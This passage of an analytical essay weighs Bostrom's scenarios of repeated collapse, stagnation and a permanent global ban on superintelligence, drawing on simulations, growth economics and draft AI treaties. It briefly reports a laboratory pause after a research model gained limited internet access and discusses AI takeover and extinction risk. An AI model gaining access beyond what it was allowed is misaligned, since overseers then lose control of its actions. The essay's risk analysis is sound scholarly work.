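| Restoration (rebuilding after a collapse) | 7.5 | 0.57 |
| Ouroboros (repeated growth and collapse) | 2 | 0.87 |
| Deus Ex Machina (expanding machine civilization) | 1.5 | 0.91 |
| Transhumanism (heavily engineered, no scarcity) | None in about two-thirds of runs | 0.99 |
| Golden Age and Out of Eden (stable abundance) | 0 | 1.00 |

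Seven of the ten scenarios collapsed in every run. These were the first four in the table; Wild West, a world of fierce competition for resources; Big Brother is Watching, an autocracy that collapsed nearly ten times on average; and Sword of Damocles, a fragile high-technology world that collapsed about 4.5 times.

The scenarios aren't a random sample of futures, and the inputs largely determine the results, so this doesn't imply a 70% chance of collapse. Golden Age and Out of Eden can't collapse, because Blanco and colleagues set both their resource depletion and their disaster risk to zero. Transhumanism has far more resources than it can use up in the time, and a disaster risk of 1 in 2,000 a year. That risk gives it a 61% chance of getting through 1,000 years, close to the simulation's result.

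The sensitivity tests, which varied four parameters one at a time in the seven collapse-prone scenarios, are more informative. They showed that depletion (δ) and recovery (r_f) were important, and that small changes near certain thresholds could greatly change the duty cycle. In Sword of Damocles, however, disaster risk mattered most, because random disasters usually caused collapse long before resources ran out.

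The rules explain much of this. Without random disasters, each active period after the first lasts A = r_f × R₀/δ years, where R₀ is the original stock, so the long-run duty cycle is A/(A + r_d). Restoring twice as much after a collapse, using resources half as fast and halving the dormant period all have the same effect on the duty cycle, which suggests that faster rebuilding could matter as much as saving resources. Blanco and colleagues recommend work on messages and archives that people could still understand long after a collapse.

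### Ouroboros

Ouroboros, a story by Haqq-Misra and colleagues, comes closest to Bostrom's second family, repeated collapse. Oligarchs take power after an AI catastrophe and strip the Earth of value, hoping to eventually transcend the human condition. Specialized tools improve, but people understand less and less of how whole systems work. The very rich build bunkers underground and on the moon. After 1,000 years, civilization is in the middle of its third period of growth.

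The simulated version starts with 800 units of resources and uses 1.3 a year, so the first collapse comes after about 615 years. Civilization is dormant for 70 years and then recovers 35% of its original stock, or 280 units, which lasts another 215 years. The second collapse comes around year 900, and growth resumes around year 970. Civilization is therefore active for about 860 years out of 1,000, almost exactly the duty cycle in the table.

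Blanco and colleagues varied the recovery fraction and the depletion rate to see whether the cycle was stable. Civilization collapsed three times in 1,000 years when it recovered 15% or less of its resources, twice when it recovered between 20% and 50%, and once when it recovered 60%. The number of collapses ranged from none with slow depletion and good recovery to eight with fast depletion and poor recovery. They conclude that some combinations sustain the cycle while others dampen or end it.

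The simulation's rules don't support that conclusion. With 60% recovery, the second collapse would come around year 1,054, just after the simulation stops. With depletion of 0.5 a year instead of 1.3, the first collapse would come in year 1,600. The cycles get longer, but they never end under these rules.

If the baseline version ran indefinitely, every later cycle would have 215 active years and 70 dormant ones, and the duty cycle would drift down from 0.87 to about 0.75. Technology would also settle into a loop, climbing to about 81% of its starting level, falling to 48% and climbing again. This loop is an attractor, because a civilization that began with ten times as much technology would end up in it too.

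This cycle runs forever without careful calibration because the simulation's rules include no extinction and no posthuman breakthrough, which makes every b_n zero from the start. It is therefore not a counterexample to Bostrom. The paper mentions "occasional extinction" in Transhumanism, but its equations revive every civilization that falls. If the oligarchs had even a small constant chance of achieving the transcendence they want, the cycle would eventually end.

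### How much the simulation can tell us

Blanco and colleagues based their assumed values for collapse and recovery on the scenarios. For example, they assumed that a single ruler can organize recovery faster than a group of oligarchs. They admit that steady linear growth leaves out sudden changes such as the arrival of artificial general intelligence. Some of their choices also fit the scenarios badly. Ouroboros begins with an AI catastrophe, but the simulation gives it no risk of disaster. Living with the Land and Restoration had stopped growing in the earlier study, but in the simulation their technology grows faster than in any other scenario.

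That last mismatch hardly affects the collapses, because technology has no influence on them in the model. A civilization with fusion power and asteroid mines runs out of resources on the same date as one with neither. This is a serious flaw in a model of endless cycles, since new technology is one of the main ways a civilization might escape them. The authors suggest adding the effect of technology on collapse in future work.

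The model also lets resources recover too much after a collapse. Ouroboros recovers 35% of its *original* stock every time, however many civilizations have already used it. That might be realistic for forests, but not for coal. If each civilization recovered only 35% of what the previous one had started with, all the active periods after the first collapse would total only 331 years, however long the simulation ran. Humanity's future would then look much more like a very low plateau than an endless cycle.

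### What advanced AI does to the cycle

For the cycle to continue, every civilization has to collapse after it becomes able to ruin itself and before it leaves the human condition. Advanced AI would probably shorten this dangerous period by speeding up research. In the earlier example of a 0.5% yearly risk of ruinous war, cutting the period from 300 years to 100 halved the total risk. It reduces the chance of repeated collapse much more. If every such war caused a collapse and people always recovered, about 8% of histories would still be cycling after ten dangerous periods of 300 years each, but fewer than 1 in 10,000 would be after ten of 100 years each.

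The faster passage could also be more dangerous, but that wouldn't necessarily keep the cycle going. If AI killed everyone, the cycle would end, just as it would with a breakthrough. Bostrom suggests that creating superintelligence would carry grave risks, but that a civilization that survived the transition would have much better prospects because superintelligent planning would guide it. A regime that used AI to prevent war and revolt could also end the cycle, without humanity ever becoming posthuman.

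Advanced AI would not necessarily end the cycle of collapse and recovery. Countries that have it could still fight a ruinous war, or people could defeat a hostile AI but lose their power grids and factories. However, for AI to keep causing collapses forever, it would have to be strong enough to bring down civilization everywhere, never strong enough to kill all the survivors, and never reliable enough to help people prevent the next collapse. This is the balancing problem Bostrom raised, and the balance becomes harder to maintain as AI becomes more capable.

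Perhaps most rebuilt civilizations would collapse before they developed advanced AI, especially if fuel was scarce and chips were hard to make. Even then, occasional successes would make a long run of cycles much less likely. Suppose an era without advanced AI has a 2% chance of ending the cycle of collapse and recovery. If no era ever reached advanced AI, 36% of histories would still be cycling after 50 eras. If one era in four reached it, and AI ended the cycle in 60% of those, the figure would drop to about 1 in 8,000.

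An endless cycle of collapse and recovery is most plausible if something always destroys civilization before it can build advanced AI. Our civilization is already building very capable AI systems, so any such mechanism would have to take effect soon.

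## Judging whether progress could level off without anyone deciding it

A civilization that escapes repeated collapse might still stop progressing before it becomes posthuman and never resume, which would be a plateau in Bostrom's sense. But if nobody had chosen to stop, people would keep trying to make progress, because patients would still want cures and companies would still want better products. Whatever held progress back would have to block every attempt for as long as the plateau lasted.

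### Stopping now or stopping later

Bostrom points out that if progress stopped near today's level, humanity would have reached its final condition during what the historian Vaclav Smil considers the period of fastest change in recorded history. If the economy kept growing as fast as it did in the half-century before Bostrom wrote, the world would be seven times richer by 2050 and almost 50 times richer by 2100. This trend doesn't prove that growth will last, but it would be an odd coincidence if growth stopped for good just now. Baum and colleagues also doubt that a civilization broadly like ours could persist into the distant future. Even if present trends merely continued, they would probably produce a very different civilization over centuries.

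A later plateau avoids the coincidence, but something would have to stop growth above today's level and below the posthuman one. Bostrom considers two ways this could happen without anyone deciding it. The laws of nature could make further progress impossible, or the remaining steps could be too hard. He also considers a third, in which humanity decides not to take those steps.

### Physical law and hard steps

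Bostrom quickly rejects the first explanation. The laws of physics appear to permit a posthuman condition, and he sees no fundamental obstacle to developing the technologies for it.

Difficulty is a better explanation, but most kinds of difficulty only cause delay. If humanity had to solve 1,000 hard problems to become posthuman, and solved them one after another at an average of 50 years each, it would still get there after 50,000 years.

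This reply is weaker if each step is much harder than the last. If the first step took 10 years and each later step took twice as long as the one before, 13 steps would take about 82,000 years and 20 steps more than 10 million. Progress would still only be delayed, but within Bostrom's horizon of 100,000 years the delay would look like a plateau.

A difficulty could block progress permanently only if people couldn't break it into feasible steps. Bostrom describes enormously complex systems that fail if anything is wrong with them, and that nobody can build by trial and error or assemble from separately tested parts. For example, suppose a machine has 1,000 parts, each with a 99% chance of working. If engineers can test the parts first, they need to make about 1,010 to get 1,000 good ones. If they can only switch on the finished machine and start again when it fails, they need about 23,000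 attempts on average, or more than 10^43 if the machine has 10,000 parts.

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* that making complex systems safer often backfires, because each safety device adds parts that can interact in unexpected ways. Bostrom gives the example of a site that hires more guards, which raises the risk that an attacker can recruit one of them. If each guard has a 1% chance of being corruptible, there is about a 10% chance that at least one of ten guards is corruptible, and a 63% chance with a hundred. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier has similarly argued that software development has hit a complexity barrier.

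Bostrom finds these arguments problematic, and points out that a plateau requires such barriers in every field that could lead to a posthuman condition, including biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI. If three fields each had an independent 50% chance of being blocked, the chance that all three would be blocked is only 12.5%. A single cause that affected all of them would make a plateau more likely. A limit on how complex a society can become might be such a cause, but Bostrom doubts that the necessary technologies require a much more complex society than ours.

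This kind of barrier seems least likely in AI. Evolution produced the human brain by trial and error, so a very complex intelligent system can arise without anyone designing its parts. Developers train neural networks in a loosely similar way, by making many small adjustments and keeping those that improve the results. Perrow's warning still applies to the finished systems, but a serious enough accident would be more likely to cause a collapse than a plateau.

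### Ideas that get harder to find

Progress could also fade because each new idea takes more research than the last. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treat growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. They found research effort was rising substantially across many industries, products and firms, while research productivity was falling sharply. It now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to keep the density of computer chips doubling about every two years.

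The essay *Ideas getting harder to find* points out that this alone doesn't imply stagnation, and a simple equation shows why. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, uses

growth rate of knowledge = α × N^λ / A^β

Here N is the number of people, A is the stock of knowledge and α is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra people help, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. A growing population can make up for the increasing difficulty. With a constant population, knowledge still increases without limit, but ever more slowly.

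"Without limit" can be misleading here, because income can keep growing and still be very close to a plateau. With λ = 1 and β = 3, one of the estimates Jones uses, and growth starting at 1% a year, a constant population would be about 3 times richer after 1,000 years and only 14 times richer after 100,000.

### A shrinking population

Jones is mainly interested in what happens if the population falls. A stable population needs slightly more than two births per woman, and the United Nations figures he cites are 1.8 for the United States, 1.7 for China and 1.4 for Japan. In his simplest model, ideas don't get harder to find, and the growth rate of knowledge is proportional to the population. If the population shrinks at a rate η and income per person initially grows at a rate g, income approaches a ceiling:

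final income = initial income × e^(g/η)

The ceiling exists because a population that keeps shrinking can do only a finite amount of further research. If it shrinks by 1% a year, all its future research would equal what today's population could do in 100 years. If growth also starts at 1%, income levels off at about 2.7 times its present level. When Jones also assumes that ideas get harder to find, final income is only 60–90% above today's, and knowledge gets halfway to its ceiling in roughly 85 to 133 years.

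He also finds that a society can wait too long to raise its birth rate. In his calibrated model, once productivity growth has fallen below about 0.1% a year, even the best policy leads to stagnation. By then there is so much knowledge per person that the ideas an extra child might add are worth very little, so the best policy no longer raises births enough to restore growth.

This is a good explanation of how growth could stop for centuries, but not of a permanent plateau. At a decline of 1% a year, 8 billion people would shrink to one person in about 2,300 years, so this future would count as extinction. If the population stabilized first, research would continue, though perhaps extremely slowly. On the same assumptions as before, 80 million people would need 100,000 years to make the progress that 8 billion could make in 1,000. Jones also notes that evolution might eventually favor groups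 with high fertility, and the population would then grow again.

### Limits to energy and expansion

Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009) argue in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* that exponential growth in the use of Earth's resources can't continue indefinitely, because the planet has a finite mass and receives sunlight at a constant rate. They argue that a civilization must either slow its growth or collapse, and suggest this might explain why nobody has seen evidence of aliens spreading through the galaxy.

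Even unlimited clean energy wouldn't remove the problem, because all the energy people use ends up as heat. *Kardashev's Conundrum* (2026) cites Balbi and Lingam's calculation that waste heat would make a planet like Earth uninhabitable within about 1,000 years if energy use grew by 1% a year. By then energy use would have grown about 21,000-fold. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) adds that slower growth would give a civilization more time, but the danger would remain as long as energy use kept rising.

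These limits apply only to how much energy a civilization uses. They might keep a trillion people from living on Earth as we do, but a cure for aging doesn't require energy use to double every 70 years. Haqq-Misra and Baum themselves think a civilization that grew slowly could still settle other worlds.

Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, predict a more dramatic end to growth. They start from research showing that when a city grows, its wealth, patents, crime and total energy use grow faster than its population. These quantities grow roughly as N^β, where N is the population and β is about 1.2. In the growth equation fitted to cities, population and energy demand then approach infinity in a finite time. A major innovation can reset the process, but the time until the next crisis is proportional to 1/N^(β − 1). With β at 1.2, a population ten times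 as large has 37% less time.

Wong and Bartlett suggest that the internet may be turning the world into one giant city. If so, crises would eventually come faster than people could innovate, and civilization would burn out. The alternative is an "awakening", in which people recognize the danger in time and deliberately put stability ahead of growth. Their examples of smaller awakenings include the ban on ozone-depleting chemicals and the moratorium on whaling. They also think interactions between AI systems could raise β. If it rose above 2, the time between crises would shrink to zero by a fixed date.

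Jackson and Criado-Perez (2024) reply in *Why the Fermi paradox may not be well explained* that a pattern found in cities needn't hold for a whole civilization. The pattern doesn't even hold for all cities, since crime in Indian cities grows more slowly than population. They add that the collapses Wong and Bartlett cite, such as those of Angkor and Babylon, were only local. The objection is convincing, and Wong and Bartlett admit there is no evidence for their hypothesis yet.

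Even if they are right, neither outcome would be an unchosen plateau, because burnout is a collapse and an awakening is a choice. They do describe one way civilization could level off by accident, in which virtual worlds absorb most of humanity's attention and civilization no longer needs to grow. But that future would probably count as posthuman under Bostrom's sensory criterion.

### Machines that do research

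The economic arguments assume that only people do research. If machines can do it too, N in Jones's equation is no longer just the human population and could grow while that population shrinks. Jones says AI might keep living standards rising even with fewer people.

This has already begun in mathematics. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) describes how OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems and in October 2026 published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of results. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. In another field, researchers look for the largest network in which each point has a limited number of links and any two points are at most a few steps apart. A public table lists the largest known network for 126 versions of this problem, and its maintainers logged 192 new records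 between January 1 and October 7, 2026.

AI is also helping to develop AI. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that on one benchmark for reproducing research results, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had practically solved the benchmark fifteen months later. According to Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, the computing power needed to train a model to a given level falls about sixfold each year. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best scores rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before.

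None of this refutes Bloom and colleagues, because the resources going into AI have also increased enormously. Ideas may be getting harder to find even while progress speeds up. But companies can now add research labor by buying chips, without waiting for a new generation of researchers to grow up.

### What still slows research down

More research labor doesn't speed up everything equally. The forum post *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI makes engineering at AI companies 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Engineering is only part of the work, and progress also depends on computing power for experiments and training. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a model in which the length of the tasks AI can complete grows more slowly if growth in computing power slows. The model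 assumes that AI can't keep improving rapidly through better software alone.

Most sciences also require experiments. DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, points out that beam time at particle accelerators and observing time on telescopes are limited. Energy and manufacturing capacity are limited too. A model can't use a measurement that nobody has made, however well it reasons. He describes an AI system that generated ideas for up to 2,000 rounds. After a few hundred, its new concepts got no further from its starting point, and it was mostly finding connections among ideas it already had.

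Checking new ideas is another bottleneck. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) discusses how scientists will validate the many ideas that AI will generate. Computers can check many of the new mathematical proofs, but a proposed drug still has to go through trials.

AI systems can also fail to take measurements in the right place. *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery* (2026) tested them on a simulated system whose true law had a narrow feature that early measurements could miss. The model Sonnet 5.5 found the law in all 10 trials where it took at least three measurements across that region, but getting it to measure there was the hard part. The proposed remedy is to spread early experiments more widely, so this looks like a fault that people can fix.

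### Whether a bottleneck could be permanent

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call such bottlenecks "weak links". In their model every task is essential, so even infinite output from most tasks leaves total output finite. Suppose, for example, that research consists of ten steps that each take equally long. If AI makes nine of them instant, research becomes ten times as fast and can then speed up further only if the tenth step does.

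Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks the importance economists give to weak links largely explains why they expect so much less growth from AI than people in the industry do. But neither of Jones and Tonetti's simulations levels off. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth accelerates slowly to 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy becomes like the computer industry, the model gives infinite income around 2060. Infinite income is impossible in a real economy, but the result shows how much depends on whether machines take over the last few tasks.

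According to their history of the American economy, if businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, productivity growth between then and 2023 would have been 87% lower, even though existing machines kept improving. Progress could therefore level off permanently if every route to a posthuman condition required a step that no machine could ever do and that people never got better at. A shrinking population would make this worse, because the total amount of work people could ever do on that step would be finite.

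It is hard to find a step in research that would make progress level off without anyone deciding it. Experiments are slow, but people and robots can build more laboratories. Checking results takes time, but it is a kind of reasoning that AI can increasingly do. A human might always have to approve a risky trial, but withholding that approval forever would be a decision to stop.

A very long slowdown is much more plausible than a permanent plateau. If AI stalled because chips and energy became too expensive, the older arguments would mostly apply again. Ideas would keep getting harder to find while the number of people looking for them fell, and income might barely rise for thousands of years. Even then, humanity could become posthuman if a cure for aging needed a few more discoveries rather than a much richer world.

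## Judging a permanent global renunciation of advanced AI

Even if progress wouldn't level off by itself, people could decide to stop it. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, argued in the magazine *Wired* for "relinquishment", by which he meant that humanity should stop developing technologies that are too dangerous and limit its pursuit of the knowledge behind them. He worried most about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology.

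Such a decision would produce a plateau only if it was global and permanent. Bostrom raises four difficulties, and anyone who predicts a plateau of this kind has to answer them:

- What would make enough people unwilling to continue, when innovation now seems almost impossible to stop?
- How would the decision take effect everywhere, so that no country and no underground movement could carry on the research?
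- What would keep later generations from reversing it for tens of thousands of years?
- How could anyone enforce it without tools, such as mind control, that would themselves make life posthuman?

Even a perfect ban on advanced AI wouldn't guarantee a plateau, because people might still cure aging or greatly increase human intelligence. But a plateau is hard to imagine without such a ban, since AI that could do most intellectual work would speed up research on every other route to a posthuman condition.

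### What the current proposals would ban

None of the best-known proposals would ban advanced AI permanently. In late 2025, tens of thousands of researchers, public figures and others signed the Statement on Superintelligence. They called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can build it safely and control it, and strong public support for building it. The statement is a public appeal with no means of enforcement.

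*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is a draft treaty that would put such a prohibition into practice. Its main limits apply to training, the process that sets a model's parameters, and depend on how many arithmetic operations (FLOP) a training run uses in total.

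| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval, monitoring and approved methods |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

These limits are strict. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the maximum. Scher and colleagues say their numbers are guesses that need more study. They set the limits low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build narrow systems such as self-driving cars.

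The draft treaty has unlimited duration, but its drafters, Scher and colleagues, don't intend it to last forever. They suggest lifting the restrictions once researchers have a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), experts agree that the researchers' methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse are in place.

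AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project's researchers call this course Plan A and present it as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), they think people can slow the development of superintelligence but can't prevent it. In the scenario, AI systems reach the level of top human experts in the mid-2030s, and governments then hold them there while the systems help with alignment research. Plan A therefore bans superintelligence temporarily but never bans advanced AI.

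A conditional ban could become permanent if its condition were never met. In an interview described by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, says that Plan A allows the pause to continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. The ban called for in the 2025 statement could also continue indefinitely if scientists never reached agreement. A government that wanted a permanent ban might find it easier to get a conditional one and then repeatedly judge that the conditions hadn't been met.

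### Where the will would come from

The most obvious motive for a ban is fear of extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI make this case in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They think a country whose leaders understood the danger would have no reason to race to build advanced AI, because the race would lead to its own destruction. They compare this with North Korea, which built nuclear weapons illegally but hasn't used them.

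This argument is strong if leaders think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, but much weaker if they see a 10% chance of that and a 90% chance of enormous wealth and power. Scher and colleagues say many experts put the risk of extinction at around 10%, and argue that this should be enough. That might satisfy a cautious government, but a permanent ban also has to satisfy governments that are losing a war or falling behind a rival.

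Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the scenario attributes China's present reluctance to ignorance of the risk. Chinese leaders might understand the risk fully and still prefer AI that they control to better AI under international inspection. He also points out that the terms most attractive to China, such as access to American research and time to catch up, are the most likely to make the United States refuse. Plan A doesn't predict an easy agreement either, and puts the chance that something like it happens at 5–20%.

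By December 2026, governments and companies had agreed to far less than a permanent renunciation. In November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that they promised some outside testing and shared warnings about serious incidents, but set no common limits on risk, and that neither the United States nor China signed. In the United States, six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), but neither their promises nor the Paris Call stops anyone from training a more capable model.

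Pauses by individual laboratories have been short. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one that ran from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. In August the company had announced a two-week pause that covered only some of its training. These pauses show that a laboratory can stop briefly to fix a particular problem, but they are little evidence that the whole world would stop permanently.

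Even if a frightening accident created the will for a ban, a successful ban would tend to weaken that will. People who had lived for 200 years without a disaster might conclude that their ancestors had exaggerated the danger. They would also know about the deaths that advanced AI might have prevented.

### How a ban could reach everyone

A ban by one country would achieve little. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the leading Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the ban elsewhere, the next developers would probably catch up within a couple of years.

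The plan relies on the fact that training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips. Governments would find the existing chips through sales records, mandatory reports, satellite images and electricity use. They would then move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored facilities. Inspectors there would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones, and other inspectors would track new chips from the factory.

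Sixteen H100s are a sensible limit for now. Running at full speed, they would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a small hidden cluster couldn't quickly break the training limit.

Better algorithms could get around a limit on chips, so the draft would also ban some AI research. Governments would interview researchers, track where they work, and offer asylum to whistleblowers. The small number of researchers makes this more practical. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, but they admit that a few people working on a completely different approach to AI with ordinary computers might escape notice.

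The arrangement would be weakest against the United States and China, which would lead it. They would be the first members of its Executive Council, and a surprise inspection would need every member's agreement, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites. Each could still watch the other with spies and satellites. The draft also allows countries to sabotage or bomb AI facilities as a last resort, but attacking a nuclear power to enforce a ban could start a war that causes a global collapse.

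Even very good verification would miss some chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, reports an estimate that governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret program using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach a dangerous level. That delay is reassuring for a ten-year pause, but not for a ban that must last thousands of years.

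Small risks in many countries also add up. Suppose each of 195 countries has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance each year of secretly building advanced AI. The chance that at least one succeeds is then nearly 2% a year, and the ban has only a 14% chance of lasting a century.

### What earlier bans show

Governments have held back from some weapons. An international protocol prohibits lasers designed to blind people, and it has been cited as a precedent for banning a technology early. The protocol bans using these lasers in war and transferring them, but it doesn't try to prevent every test or accidental invention. Its success would therefore be weak evidence that governments could keep anyone anywhere from making a discovery.

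The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a better test because it has been in force since 1970 and has 191 parties. It probably limited the number of nuclear states. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea left the treaty and built them. The world has survived these four failures, but if even one superintelligence could end human control, a ban on AI with the same record would not be enough.

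Agreements between rivals have often ended much sooner. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to ban intermediate-range missiles indefinitely, but the United States withdrew in 2019. Alexander notes that the START treaties on long-range nuclear weapons lasted a few decades, until the final one expired in 2026, and that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

If treaties like these last 30 years on average, with a constant chance of ending each year, only about 3% would last a century. But a ban could outlast its treaty if governments signed a new one before anybody built the forbidden technology. If they managed this nine times out of ten, the chance of the ban failing would fall to about 1 in 300 a year. It would then have a 72% chance of lasting a century and a 4% chance of lasting a thousand years.

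Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the world has gone more than eighty years since the invention of the atomic bomb without a large nuclear war, and say that eighty years "might well be enough" to prepare for superintelligence. This is a good reason to take a ban of several decades seriously, but preparing for superintelligence is a much easier goal than preventing it forever.

### How long a ban would survive

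The table applies the earlier formula for a constant exit chance to a ban. The ban counts as failing only when somebody builds the forbidden AI, so a lapsed treaty alone is not a failure.

| Chance of failure each year | Survives 100 years | Survives 1,000 years | Survives 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 1 in 23,000 | Almost none |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 1 in 22,000 |
| 0.007% | 99% | 93% | 50% |

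To have an even chance of lasting for Bostrom's full horizon of 100,000 years, the ban would need an annual risk of failure no higher than about 1 in 144,000. That is lower than 1 in 87,000, one of the upper bounds on the annual risk of natural extinction derived earlier from the survival of Homo sapiens.

The only published estimates are far higher. According to Friedman, the AI 2040 team's own analysis gives about a 48% chance that their agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. At a constant risk, that is about 6% a year, and only about 1 agreement in 700 would last a century. The figure is for Plan A, which lets AI improve and more computing power accumulate, so a stricter ban might last longer. But Hardlyworking1, in *Executive summary*, quotes the team's view that even a well-run complete halt, which they call Plan S, would "plausibly collapse within a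 decade or so".

Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a much longer halt, agree that it would have to end. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, they say governments probably can't stop AI research completely, and that with enough time, researchers would find much more efficient ways to create AI or a rogue group would get around the ban. Studying existing models might be enough to find more efficient methods, long before anyone understood the models well enough to make a superintelligence safe.

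They also don't want the ban to last forever. They guess that keeping humanity permanently at its present level would require "draconian control of people’s thoughts and activities", and they would think it a poor choice even if it didn't. They hope that humanity's descendants will explore the stars and become whatever they wish to be. They would prefer to use the time to develop biotechnology that makes people much more intelligent, so that future researchers can build superintelligence safely on the first attempt. If that worked for a large fraction of people, it could meet Bostrom's cognitive criterion before anyone built superintelligence. So even the strictest current proposal is meant to lead to posthumanity, but more slowly.

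### Why the risk of failure would grow

Assuming a constant failure rate is probably too optimistic, because dangerous AI would become easier to build. Scher and colleagues use an older estimate that the computing required for training falls threefold each year, whereas Epoch AI estimates sixfold.

Suppose, for illustration, that training the first dangerous model would take 10²⁷ operations today. The largest cluster allowed outside monitored facilities, running at full speed, would need about 2,000 years to train it. If the operations needed fell threefold each year, then after seven years the same cluster could train it in less than one year. If the ban on research slowed that fall to 10% a year, this point would come after about 72 years, and at 1% a year, after about 760. To delay it for 100,000 years, governments would have to hold the fall below about 0.008% a year. They would also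 have to prevent any sudden breakthrough like the transformer, which alone reduced the operations needed about sevenfold, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite.

More people could then break the ban each year. Suppose the chance of failure starts at 0.1% a year and grows by 5% annually. The ban would have a 7% chance of lasting a century, compared with 90% if the annual chance stayed at 0.1%. Its chance of surviving would fall to 50% after about 73 years instead of 693.

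Stockpiles of chips would make a failure more dangerous as well as more likely. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson notes that the world's computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 in the AI 2040 scenario, and another 100-fold by 2040. By the AI Futures Project's estimates, if the deal broke down in 2033, AI systems would improve one another about 25 times as fast as they would have without the delay, and if it broke down in 2040, about 600 times as fast. A year's progress might then take two weeks in 2033 or a day in 2040. A country that feared a rival might break the deal would have a reason to break it first.

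Plan A's remedy is for each side to put its data centers where the other can destroy them. Davidson doubts that leaders would destroy them, because they would have to wreck most of their own economies too, and a delay of a few days could be fatal. He would rather restrict the growth of computing power from the start. That also seems better for anyone who wants a permanent ban. Scher and colleagues would let existing chips remain in use, but they say that if governments dismantled both the chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give other countries much more time to notice and intervene.

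### Whether enforcement would make life posthuman

At first, enforcement might hardly affect most people, since inspections of data centers would mainly burden AI companies. But as the computing power needed for advanced AI fell, governments would have to monitor smaller and smaller machines. Scher and colleagues warn that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if current trends continued. They doubt that anyone could monitor them all, and think it would be wrong to try. Alexander similarly says that completely stopping improvements in chips and algorithms could require authoritarian measures or a general economic slowdown.

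This makes it very hard to answer Bostrom's last two questions together. A mild system would leave the human condition intact but probably wouldn't last. One that watched every computer and researcher might last longer but could change human life beyond recognition.

Bostrom seems right that mind control would make a society posthuman, since it would alter people's motives directly. Surveillance alone is a weaker reason to call a society posthuman. People have lived under harsh police states before, and those living under a more thorough one could still have familiar lifespans, minds and suffering. A ban enforced by surveillance alone could therefore count as a plateau, though perhaps also as an existential catastrophe.

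Scher and colleagues reply that racing to build superintelligence carries a greater risk of tyranny, because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made. They may be right about the next few decades, but over thousands of years tyrants would have many chances to take control of a permanent surveillance system.

### The case against never building it

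In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom argues directly against permanent renunciation. He compares humanity to a patient deciding whether to have dangerous surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure diseases and stop aging.

His simplest model compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it. Without it, he assumes, the average person has 40 years left to live. With it, everyone could keep a healthy 20-year-old's risk of death. He now puts the resulting life expectancy at about 1,400 years, up from the thousand or so he gave in 2009. If x is the probability that superintelligence immediately kills everyone, building it increases life expectancy when

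(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever x is below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the enormous gain in lifespan. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people could expect to live 60 more, the limit would be 33%.

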